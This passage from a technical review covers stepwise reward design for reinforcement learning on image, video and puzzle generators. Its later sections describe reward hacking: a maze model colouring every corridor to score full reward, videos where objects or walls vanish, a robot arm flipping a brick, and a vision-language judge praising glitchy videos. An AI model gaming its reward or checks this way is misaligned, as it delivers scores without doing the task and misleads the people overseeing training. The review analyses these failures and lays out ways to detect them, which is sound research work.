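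OmniSVG-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on only 700 images, with 16 programs per image. The table shows results on an illustration benchmark. DINO similarity compares the pictures using a pretrained image encoder, and pixel error is in the paper's units.

| Reward | DINO similarity | Pixel error | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 85.5 | 5.11 | 11,300 tokens |
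| Final score only | 92.9 | 5.08 | 5,700 tokens |
| Changes only | 95.9 | 2.27 | 3,500 tokens |
| Both | 97.5 | 1.17 | 2,500 tokens |

In a study, 30 participants preferred the pictures from the combined reward to those from the final score alone in 74 percent of comparisons.

The two kinds of reward also differ in how they are normalised, so the table alone doesn't prove that the gain comes from assigning credit to the right steps. In a second, more convincing experiment, Kaduri and colleagues rendered the picture only once every few commands, which keeps the total of the changes the same but makes their location less precise. Performance fell steadily as the renders became less frequent.

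The evidence for using the changes alone is weaker on TikZ. In a comparison stopped at 30 percent of the usual training, DreamSim similarity was 80.9 with the final score, 81.1 with the changes and 83.8 with both. Kaduri and colleagues describe this as the same trend as on SVG, but here the changes alone were hardly better than the final score, possibly because a TikZ command is about 20 tokens long, which makes the feedback coarser. After full training, the combined reward reached 86.9, compared with 83.9 for the final score.

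IR4RL's advantage also shrank when each model could make many attempts at an image and keep the best. Training seems mainly to have made good programs more likely, rather than teaching the model to write programs it couldn't write before.

The method works only when an unfinished program already produces output worth scoring and elements stay in place once drawn. Most code doesn't meet these conditions: half of a sorting function, for example, has no output to test.

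### Estimating the finished image during denoising

A half-denoised image is closer to the sorting function than to the half-drawn house. The whole picture is there, but under noise that reward models can't see through. Savani and colleagues get around this by estimating the finished image. So do Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*. At each denoising step, they take the current noisy state and run the deterministic sampler from there to get a clean image, which the reward model scores. Counting the steps down to 0, the reward for moving from state $t$ to state $t-1$ is the gain

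$$g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the score of the image estimated from state $t$. The gains add up to the final score minus the score estimated from the starting noise.

Savani and colleagues give an example of two generations for one prompt. The estimated score of one dips early and recovers, while that of the other drops sharply a little later, and both end at about 0.90. Ordinary GRPO would give the two almost the same advantage at every step, including the steps that made the image worse.

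The cheapest estimate takes a single step. If $v$ is the network's prediction of the direction from the clean image towards the noise, the estimate is

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$$

This estimate is an average over all the clean images that could match the noisy one, so it is blurry early in the process. For example, if a cup could still end up on either side of a plate, the estimate may show two faint cups. A reward model trained on clean images can easily misjudge such an estimate.

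In DenseGRPO, one-step estimates produced worse results than giving every step the same credit. Using more sampling steps for each estimate improved the results but took more compute. Twenty training updates took 11 GPU hours with one-step estimates, 13 with two steps and 19 when the sampler ran to the end.

Savani and colleagues use five steps and say that one to three give noisy estimates that weaken training. But the supplement to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* compares two, five and eight steps and finds that they perform about the same. One step is probably too few, but it's unclear whether two are enough.

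Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards: the accuracy of text in the image, GenEval for objects and their arrangement, and PickScore, a learned model of human preferences.

| Reward | Before training | Same credit for every step | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |

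DenseGRPO also changes how much random noise the sampler adds at each step. With the usual setting, almost every gain at one late step was negative, so there were hardly any good examples to reinforce. The step-by-step reward still helped without this change, but the results in the table combine the effects of both. In the GenEval run, a separate score for image quality fell from 4.07 before training to 3.83, compared with 4.01 under uniform credit.

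In the experiments by Savani and colleagues, the clearest benefit was faster training. Each update took longer (generation took 24.4 seconds instead of 13.7 with PickScore as the reward), but training needed only a half to a third as many updates to reach the same reward. According to the supplement, this saved 20 to 40 percent of total time. Final quality improved less. After training on PickScore, the method scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for uniform credit. In a second setting without the usual technique for strengthening the prompt's influence, both methods scored 0.60.

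The supplement also reports a longer run in which the method scored 0.87 on GenEval, compared with 0.72 for uniform credit. However, Deng and colleagues report 0.95 for uniform credit with the same base model. The runs may have differed in length or settings, but the 0.72 baseline is doubtful until someone explains the discrepancy.

#### Comparing gains across steps

The two methods normalise the gains differently. DenseGRPO compares each gain only with those at the same step in the rest of the group, while Savani and colleagues pool the gains from all steps. Here is how this works for two invented generations with two steps each:

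| Generation and step | Gain | Normalised within the step | Normalised across all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.50 | +1 | +1.46 |
| B, early | 0.30 | −1 | +0.40 |
| A, late | 0.06 | +1 | −0.87 |
| B, late | 0.04 | −1 | −0.98 |

Normalising within the step gives a late difference of 0.02 the same weight as an early difference of 0.20. If the late difference is only estimation error, training amplifies it. Pooling keeps the late difference small but gives B's early step positive credit, although it was the worse of the two. Savani and colleagues found that normalising within steps slowed training but led to a similar final reward.

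They also tried passing later gains back to earlier steps, much as IR4RL does, and saw no significant improvement. This is probably because an estimate of the finished image already includes the likely effect of the later steps. An unfinished drawing, by contrast, shows only the effect of the commands run so far.

Branching avoids the estimates. TreeGRPO, described in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), starts several generations from the same intermediate state and compares their finished images. Because the branches share everything before that state, differences in reward must come from what happened afterwards. The survey reports a 2.4-fold increase in training speed.

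For a video puzzle, blurry estimates would also be a problem for the parser. If the model hasn't yet settled on one of two corridors, the estimated last frame may show a faint line in both, and a scorer that counts changed pixels could mistake this for a branching path. Early-Step Focus avoids this problem because it scores only finished videos, but it can't distinguish a good early step from a bad one.

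### Rewarding one move at a time

A model that generates a puzzle solution as a series of images, one per move, makes it much easier to assign credit. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Planning*, train such a model, which has learned only from images and video, without text. At each point, it sees the states so far and generates several candidates for the next one. A rule-based parser works out which move each candidate shows, and the reward depends on the result:

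- 1 for a valid move that brings the player closer to the goal;
- 0 for a valid move that doesn't;
- −5 for an invalid move, such as walking through a wall or adding a new object.

Since all the candidates start from the same position, the differences in reward come from this move alone. If four candidates earn 1, 0, 0 and −5, the standard group formula gives them advantages of +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71. While invalid moves are still common, training mostly teaches the model to avoid them, and even a useless valid move becomes more likely. Once invalid moves are rare, a typical group might earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of +1.73 for the useful move and −0.58 for each of the others.

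This reward doesn't penalize moving away from the goal, which let agents in the earlier grid-world experiment collect reward by stepping back and forth. That doesn't happen here because training compares alternatives for a single move and doesn't add up rewards along the route. If the group of alternatives contains a useful move, that move gets the highest advantage.

Before reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues train the model on random walks instead of solutions. This teaches it to draw valid moves while keeping its choices varied enough for the rewards in a group to differ.

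| Task | Supervised on solutions | Per-move rewards |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (cross a frozen lake without falling into holes) | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Maze | 59.0% | 74.5% |
| MiniBehavior (fetch a printer and put it on a table) | 33.8% | 75.8% |
| Average | 56.1% | 80.6% |

The figures are for exact match, which here accepts any shortest route. The large gain over supervised training combines the effects of reinforcement learning and of rewarding each move, so it doesn't show how well a single reward for the whole route would have worked.

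Rewarding progress would be harder in Sokoban, where measuring the distance to a solution can require solving the puzzle. Penalising illegal moves doesn't require a solution, and VideoRLVR's verifier already checks every transition. A model that generated its frames in order could receive the penalty at the frame that shows the illegal push.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, apply a similar idea to conversations with a simulated dementia patient. The reward for each reply is the drop in the patient's distress and in their resistance to care, each scored from 0 to 3. They argue that these rewards are potential-based and so preserve the best policy, although their ranking of rewards within a group makes this only approximate. Even without the ranking, the final potential isn't always zero, so the total reward also favors calm endings. This is probably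 desirable, but it changes the objective.

### Partial energies for graphs and molecules

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, also build objects piece by piece, such as a molecule from fragments or a set of vertices in a graph. They are trained to sample each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of always producing the best one. The reward is often $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the object's energy, so lower energy means higher reward. If unfinished objects also have an energy, each addition can get credit for the change in energy it causes.

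Suppose the task is to choose as many vertices of a graph as possible without choosing two that share an edge. If the energy is minus the number of vertices chosen, each valid addition lowers it by 1, so the model gets a signal long before the set is complete.

A GFlowNet normally learns a quantity $F(s)$ for each state, which measures how much reward the model can reach through it. With partial energies, this becomes $F(s) = e^{-E(s)}\tilde{F}(s)$, and the network learns only $\tilde{F}$. For an addition that turns $s$ into $s'$, training tries to satisfy

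$$\tilde{F}(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = e^{-(E(s') - E(s))}\,\tilde{F}(s')\,P_B(s \mid s')$$

Here $P_F$ is the probability of making the addition and $P_B$ is the probability of undoing it when the process runs backwards. For a finished object, $\tilde{F}$ is 1.

Along any complete sequence of additions, the energy changes sum to the final energy minus the starting energy, just as the score changes do in IR4RL. The intermediate energies therefore don't affect the probabilities that a perfectly trained model assigns to finished objects. If a fragment makes a molecule worse now but allows a much better one later, the network can learn a high $\tilde{F}$ for that state, however many additions separate the two. IR4RL can't do this over long distances because its credit fades.

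Bad partial energies can still slow learning, because $\tilde{F}$ has to correct them. This is a concern for molecules, since a program that predicts how well a complete molecule binds to a protein may give meaningless scores to an incomplete one.

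## How models exploit sub-property rewards, and how to check for it

When Zhu and colleagues trained VideoRLVR without its KL penalty, the model produced a maze video with every corridor coloured in. The colour joined the start to the goal and touched no wall, so the video earned the maximum reward even though it didn't show a route. This is *reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task.

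### Filled corridors in VideoRLVR

The Maze reward multiplies a connectivity score by a wall score, and neither depends on how much the model draws in corridors off the solution path. The reward doesn't measure whether the drawing forms a single path, as every solution must. Combining the two scores differently wouldn't help, because a drawing that fills those extra corridors can already score perfectly on both.

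An all-or-nothing reward based on the paper's success test would have the same gap. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the test requires a connected path between the markers that doesn't violate the walls. A filled maze contains such a path, so a model that filled every test maze could have succeeded on 100 percent of them.

Filling the corridors also earns more on average than drawing a route, because it can't fail. Suppose a group has 15 ordinary attempts, of which ten succeed and score 1 and five fail and score 0.4, plus one filled maze that scores 1. The filled maze gets an advantage of +0.67, the same as each correct route, but the average advantage of the ordinary attempts is slightly below zero because of the five failures. Training would therefore favour filling the corridors over trying to find a route.

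Precision, the share of drawn pixels that belong to the reference path, would expose the problem. For example, if a maze of 10×10 cells has 199 open squares, counting the openings between cells, and a route through 30 cells covers 59 of those squares, then filling every open square gives a precision of about 30 percent. In the run with the KL penalty, average precision rose from 80.2 to 82.1 percent, so filled mazes can't have been common there. Zhu and colleagues don't report precision for the run without the penalty. They show one filled maze from early in training but don't say how often the model produced such mazes.

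To fix this, they kept the penalty and left the reward unchanged. A designer could instead score the missing property directly. A program can do this without a stored solution by finding the shortest route inside the coloured area and dividing its length by the area's size, both measured in squares. A clean path scores 1, and the filled maze in the example scores 59/199, or 0.30.

### What the KL penalty prevents

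VideoRLVR's KL penalty compares the policy's predictions with those of the supervised checkpoint. At each trained denoising step, it equals

$$\frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the next states that the policy and the checkpoint predict, $\sigma_k$ is the amount of noise in the step, and $D$ is the number of values in the compressed video. The checkpoint learned from example solutions to draw thin lines. If a policy fills the corridors, its predictions differ from the checkpoint's over much of the picture, so its penalty is large.

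The penalty makes a filled maze costly to reach, but the reward for it stays at the maximum. A standard result shows what this means in the ideal case. If training found the best trade-off between average reward $r$ and a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the probability of each output $y$ would be

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the checkpoint. If the checkpoint solves a certain maze in 60 percent of its videos and fills it in one video in a million, correct routes remain 600,000 times as likely as filled mazes. But if the checkpoint can't solve the maze at all, the filled version may be the most likely output with full reward. The protection is therefore weakest on the hardest puzzles. (GRPO follows this formula only roughly, because it normalises the rewards within each group. VideoRLVR also applies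 the penalty only to the first ten denoising steps.)

The penalty averages over the whole video, so it also does less to discourage small changes. Filling every corridor changes a large part of the picture, while a box that slides through a wall changes a few cells for a few frames.

In Wan-R1, Liu and colleagues found that removing the penalty did little harm. On regular mazes, exact match was 62.5 percent without the penalty, 61.1 percent at the usual weight of 0.04, and 66.7 percent at 0.1. There were about 72 test mazes, so these results differ by at most four mazes. The player reached the goal in 75.0 percent of the mazes with or without the penalty. Without it, paths were 6.7 percent longer than the shortest length, compared with 3.7 percent at the highest weight.

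The difference from VideoRLVR probably comes from the reward. Wan-R1 tracks one player and compares its path with a stored route, so colouring in the corridors would earn no reward for the path. When a reward has fewer gaps, training depends less on the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting them.

### Disappearing walls and objects

Wan-R1's path scores have a different gap, because they don't measure changes to the maze. Removing a wall partway through the video doesn't directly raise these scores, since the player still has to follow the stored route, but it doesn't lower them either. Liu and colleagues added the fidelity score to prevent this. They also trained a model with exact match as the only reward, but they don't report its fidelity, so we can't tell how common the problem was or how much the fidelity score helped.

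After training, fidelity stayed the same or improved on regular mazes, irregular mazes and Trapfield, and fell only 0.1 points on 3D mazes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains came from better reasoning rather than visual shortcuts. Sokoban doesn't fit that explanation, since its fidelity fell from 94.1 to 73.0 percent as exact match rose.

A fidelity of 73.0 means that on average 27 percent of the compared pixels had changed. Correct pushes would account for some of this if the score treats boxes as background, but moving a box or two affects only a few cells. The tracker follows only the player, so a video could match the stored route even if the boxes vanished. Liu and colleagues could check how much of the Sokoban gain is real by recounting the exact matches, leaving out any video in which walls or boxes had disappeared.

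Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, had a similar problem with objects. Their method, NewtonRewards, trains a video model to show objects falling, flying through the air and sliding on ramps. In all of these cases the acceleration should be constant. A separate program estimates the optical flow $\phi_t$, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames $t$ and $t+1$. Training then tries to minimise

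$$\lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

If an object falls 2, 4 and then 6 pixels in successive frames, the expression is $(6 - 8 + 2)^2 = 0$, as it should be. If it falls 2, 4 and then 9 pixels, the result is 9. But an empty scene has no movement, so it also gets a perfect 0. When Le and colleagues trained the model with this term alone, objects vanished from some videos.

They fixed this with a second term, which they call mass conservation. A pretrained video encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the term penalises differences between the generated video and a physics simulation of the same scene. Since the simulation always contains the object, removing it is no longer free. (The term doesn't measure mass in any physical sense. It measures whether the frames look right to the encoder.)

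The results show that a metric can easily miss this kind of failure. The table gives the improvement over the supervised model on five measures.

| Measure | Acceleration term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration error | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| Velocity error | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Position error | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| Outline distance | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Overlap with the true object | 5.6% | 14.8% |

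Acceleration error improved almost three times as much in the run with vanishing objects as in the run with both terms. It is calculated from the object's centre rather than from optical flow, but it is still so similar to the reward that it didn't reveal the problem. The run with both terms did better on the other four measures. Even so, the run with vanishing objects beat the supervised model on every measure, so someone who looked only at these numbers would have thought training had gone well.

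### Brick stacking, 2017

Robotics researchers met the same difficulties before anyone applied partial credit to generated videos. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm never learned the full task when it was rewarded only for stacked bricks, so they also rewarded intermediate stages. At each time step, the arm earned 0.125 if its fingers were near the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

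During the design of these rewards, one version measured the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm learned to earn the grasp reward by flipping the brick over. The reward should also have required the whole brick to leave the table. In another version, the arm learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the grasp reward didn't depend on whether the arm could then stack the brick.

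A third version of the arm settled for a safe failure by holding on to the brick instead of stacking it. Stacking meant losing the grasping reward for a moment before the stacking reward began. With 60 time steps left, for example, holding the brick earns another 15 points, stacking it successfully earns up to 60, and dropping it earns nothing. Letting go then gives a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, which an untrained arm can't manage.

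The arm solved the task once Popov and colleagues added rewards that rose smoothly as it moved towards the first brick and then carried it towards the second. They also found that they could avoid partial credit by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an arm they had already trained, so that some attempts began with the brick almost in place. Rewarded only for stacking the bricks, the arm then learned the task within a million time steps in every training run. A maze model could similarly start from a picture with part of the route already drawn. But this method needs example solutions, which Popov and colleagues got from their earlier arm.

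### Learned scores as rewards

All the scores so far come from programs that measure something specific, though sometimes the wrong thing. A designer can instead ask a general vision-language model whether a video solves the task. Liu and colleagues tried this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct the maze rules and asking it for a score.

The video model learned to show the player moving smoothly along the wrong path. The reward had no reliable check of the route. In one case, the judge gave a video with visible glitches a perfect 1.0 and wrote that there were "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present". Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with the scores from the tracked path.

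| Training on regular mazes | Exact match | Success rate | Precision | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% | 10.3% |
| Learned judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% | 2.2% |
| Tracked path | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 5.2% |

Training with the judge made the model worse on every measure except extra path length, which looks better than in either of the other rows. This is probably because that measure covers only videos that reach the goal, which may now be mostly those with easy mazes. The experiment tested only one judge, with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better.

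Rewards for ordinary images usually depend on learned models, because no program can check whether a picture of a bear looks right. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro with several of these rewards to see what each one led to:

- HPS, a model of human preferences, led to bright, oversaturated pictures. Scores for matching the prompt fell, and the 1-billion-parameter model's results began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps.
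- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are there, led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. Scores for visual quality fell.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, had much the same effect as the detector.

Adding the preference score to the detector score made training more stable, but the pictures were still too saturated. All four versions also produced broken objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

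To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, in which one image was clean and the other had a visible defect. The preference model scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, which is little better than chance. The detector scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs and the defective one higher in 13, and gave both images the same score in the other 143. The preference score varies for reasons unrelated to the defect, and the detector's score is usually the same with or without it, so neither reward does much to train the policy to avoid defects.

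Their solution was another learned score, ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward was higher for the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs. The next table shows its effect on realism, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 1 on a separate set of prompts.

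| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but it usually lowered the aesthetic score when HPS was part of the reward. The other rewards did less damage than the description of broken objects suggests. All of them made the small model's images more realistic than before, and only HPS and the detector, each used alone, made the large model's images less realistic. GPT-4o is itself a learned judge, so it may also fail to detect some of the defects.

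ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the same model that failed as a maze judge. It may have worked here because the question was narrower, the answer was visible in a single image, and other rewards covered the rest of the task. A learned score is therefore more plausible as one of several sub-scores than as the score for the whole task.

### Scoring degenerate outputs before training

Some of these gaps are easy to find in advance. A designer can list outputs that take no skill, such as an unchanged picture or a picture filled with one colour, and compute the reward each would earn. The table does this for the published formulas. Zhu and colleagues observed the filled maze, but the other scores are calculated from the stated weights and definitions, not taken from reported results.

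| Output | Score | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| VideoRLVR, Maze: nothing drawn | 0 | Connectivity is 0 |
| VideoRLVR, Maze: every corridor filled | 1 | None |
| VideoRLVR, FlowFree: unchanged board | 0.35 | Only endpoint preservation counts; the dots may add a little for coverage |
| VideoRLVR, FlowFree: five colours, all empty cells painted red | Up to 0.64 | Red forms one region, and branches are allowed |
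| VideoRLVR, Sokoban: nothing moves | Up to 0.5 | Standing still is a valid transition, and no box starts on a target |
| Wan-R1: nothing moves | 0.2 | Fidelity is 1 and the path scores are 0 |

The red board scores 0.64: 0.35 for the dots, 0.20 for coverage, and 0.09 for valid paths and connected regions, which is a fifth of the 0.45 available because only red is connected. This board is the FlowFree equivalent of the filled maze, though it earns far less than a solution.

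GRPO compares outputs within a group, so whether a score like 0.35 is a problem depends on how the model's normal attempts score. The flawed 4×4 board from the earlier example scores 0.79. In a group of attempts like that, an unchanged board would get a negative advantage, and training would make it less likely. The designer should score a few hundred outputs from the supervised checkpoint and see where degenerate outputs would rank among them.

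Sokoban carries more risk of rewarding motionless videos. An attempt that places no boxes and makes one illegal move in 80 transitions earns 0.494, slightly less than a motionless video. In a group with 15 such attempts and one motionless video, the motionless video gets an advantage of +3.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward gap. The supervised checkpoint solved only 2.9 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, so groups in which no attempt places a box may not be rare.

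Subtracting 0.5 from every Sokoban reward wouldn't change this, because GRPO already subtracts the group mean. Counting only the transitions in which something moves would stop the motionless video from earning credit, provided the program returns 0 when nothing moves. But a video in which the player just steps left and right would still earn 0.5. Multiplying the two Sokoban scores would give both videos 0. It would also give 0 to an attempt that pushes a box most of the way to its target, so the designer would need a graded score based on each box's remaining distance.

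The same check would have caught the programs that print a fixed string. Blank images are less of a concern for VVR because Li and colleagues use a penalty factor to stop the model from exploiting one easy requirement.

It's best to run the check on real videos with the actual parser, because the formulas assume that the parser reads every cell correctly. A second version of the check starts from correct solutions and adds one fault to each, such as a side branch, a second player, or a wall that disappears for ten frames. If the reward barely falls, training will do little to prevent that fault. The 202 image pairs that Hong and colleagues collected are a test of this kind.

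Both versions can find only the gaps that someone thinks of. A designer picturing thin lines might not have thought of filling the corridors, even though it seems obvious in hindsight. A short training run without the KL penalty can help, because the model then searches for high-scoring outputs with fewer restrictions. Zhu and colleagues found their filled maze this way, early in GRPO training, when they say such behaviour is most visible. A short run will still miss exploits that take longer to develop.

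### Checks during training

The total reward rises during training whether or not the model is exploiting it, so the designer should log each sub-score separately, next to a stricter test of success that isn't part of the reward. If a sub-score such as coverage keeps rising while the number of solved boards stays flat, the model is improving something that doesn't lead to solutions. The designer should also log how much each sub-score varies within groups, which shows whether its weight has any effect.

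The stricter test has to include something that the reward leaves out. If both leave out the same property, a model that exploits the omission will raise both scores. In VideoRLVR, the success rate for Maze isn't strict enough because it measures the same two properties as the reward. Precision is a better check because it would fall if the model started to fill corridors. In NewtonRewards, acceleration error was too close to the reward, and position error was a better guide.

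Averages can also hide a rare exploit. If 1 percent of maze videos were filled in, with a precision of 30 percent instead of 80, average precision would drop by only half a percentage point. If the designer keeps choosing the checkpoint or the weights that do best on the stricter test, the test gradually becomes part of what training optimises. A final test that is not used for those decisions avoids this.

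When the reward and the test begin to diverge, the quickest response is to stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that early stopping halts training before the model collapses but does not remove the cause. Resuming training with the same reward would probably lead to the same exploit.

Removing one component of the reward at a time shows what each contributes. Le and colleagues found that objects vanish without the mass term. When they removed the acceleration term instead, the average improvement fell from 9.8 to 0.3 percent, so the mass term alone isn't enough for the model to learn the motion. Neither VideoRLVR nor Wan-R1 has a full set of these runs. FlowFree would need four, one for each sub-score, and the run without endpoint preservation would show whether its weight of 0.35 has any effect. Each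 run takes as much compute as the original, and small differences between single runs may be chance. The method also can't identify a property missing from the reward, so removing either of the two Maze scores wouldn't have shown that a third was needed.

Someone should also look at the outputs, starting with the highest-scoring ones. A filled maze or a merged bear is easy to spot, and sorting by reward brings such cases to the top. Random sampling is much less efficient. If 1 percent of videos contain an exploit, it takes about 300 random videos to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The most important videos to check are those with a high reward and a low result on the stricter test.

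People will miss small or brief faults, such as an illegal push in one of 80 transitions or a wall that disappears for half a second. Smooth, purposeful movement may also mislead them, as it did the learned judge. For a puzzle with known rules, it helps to step through the video and compare each frame with the correct board.
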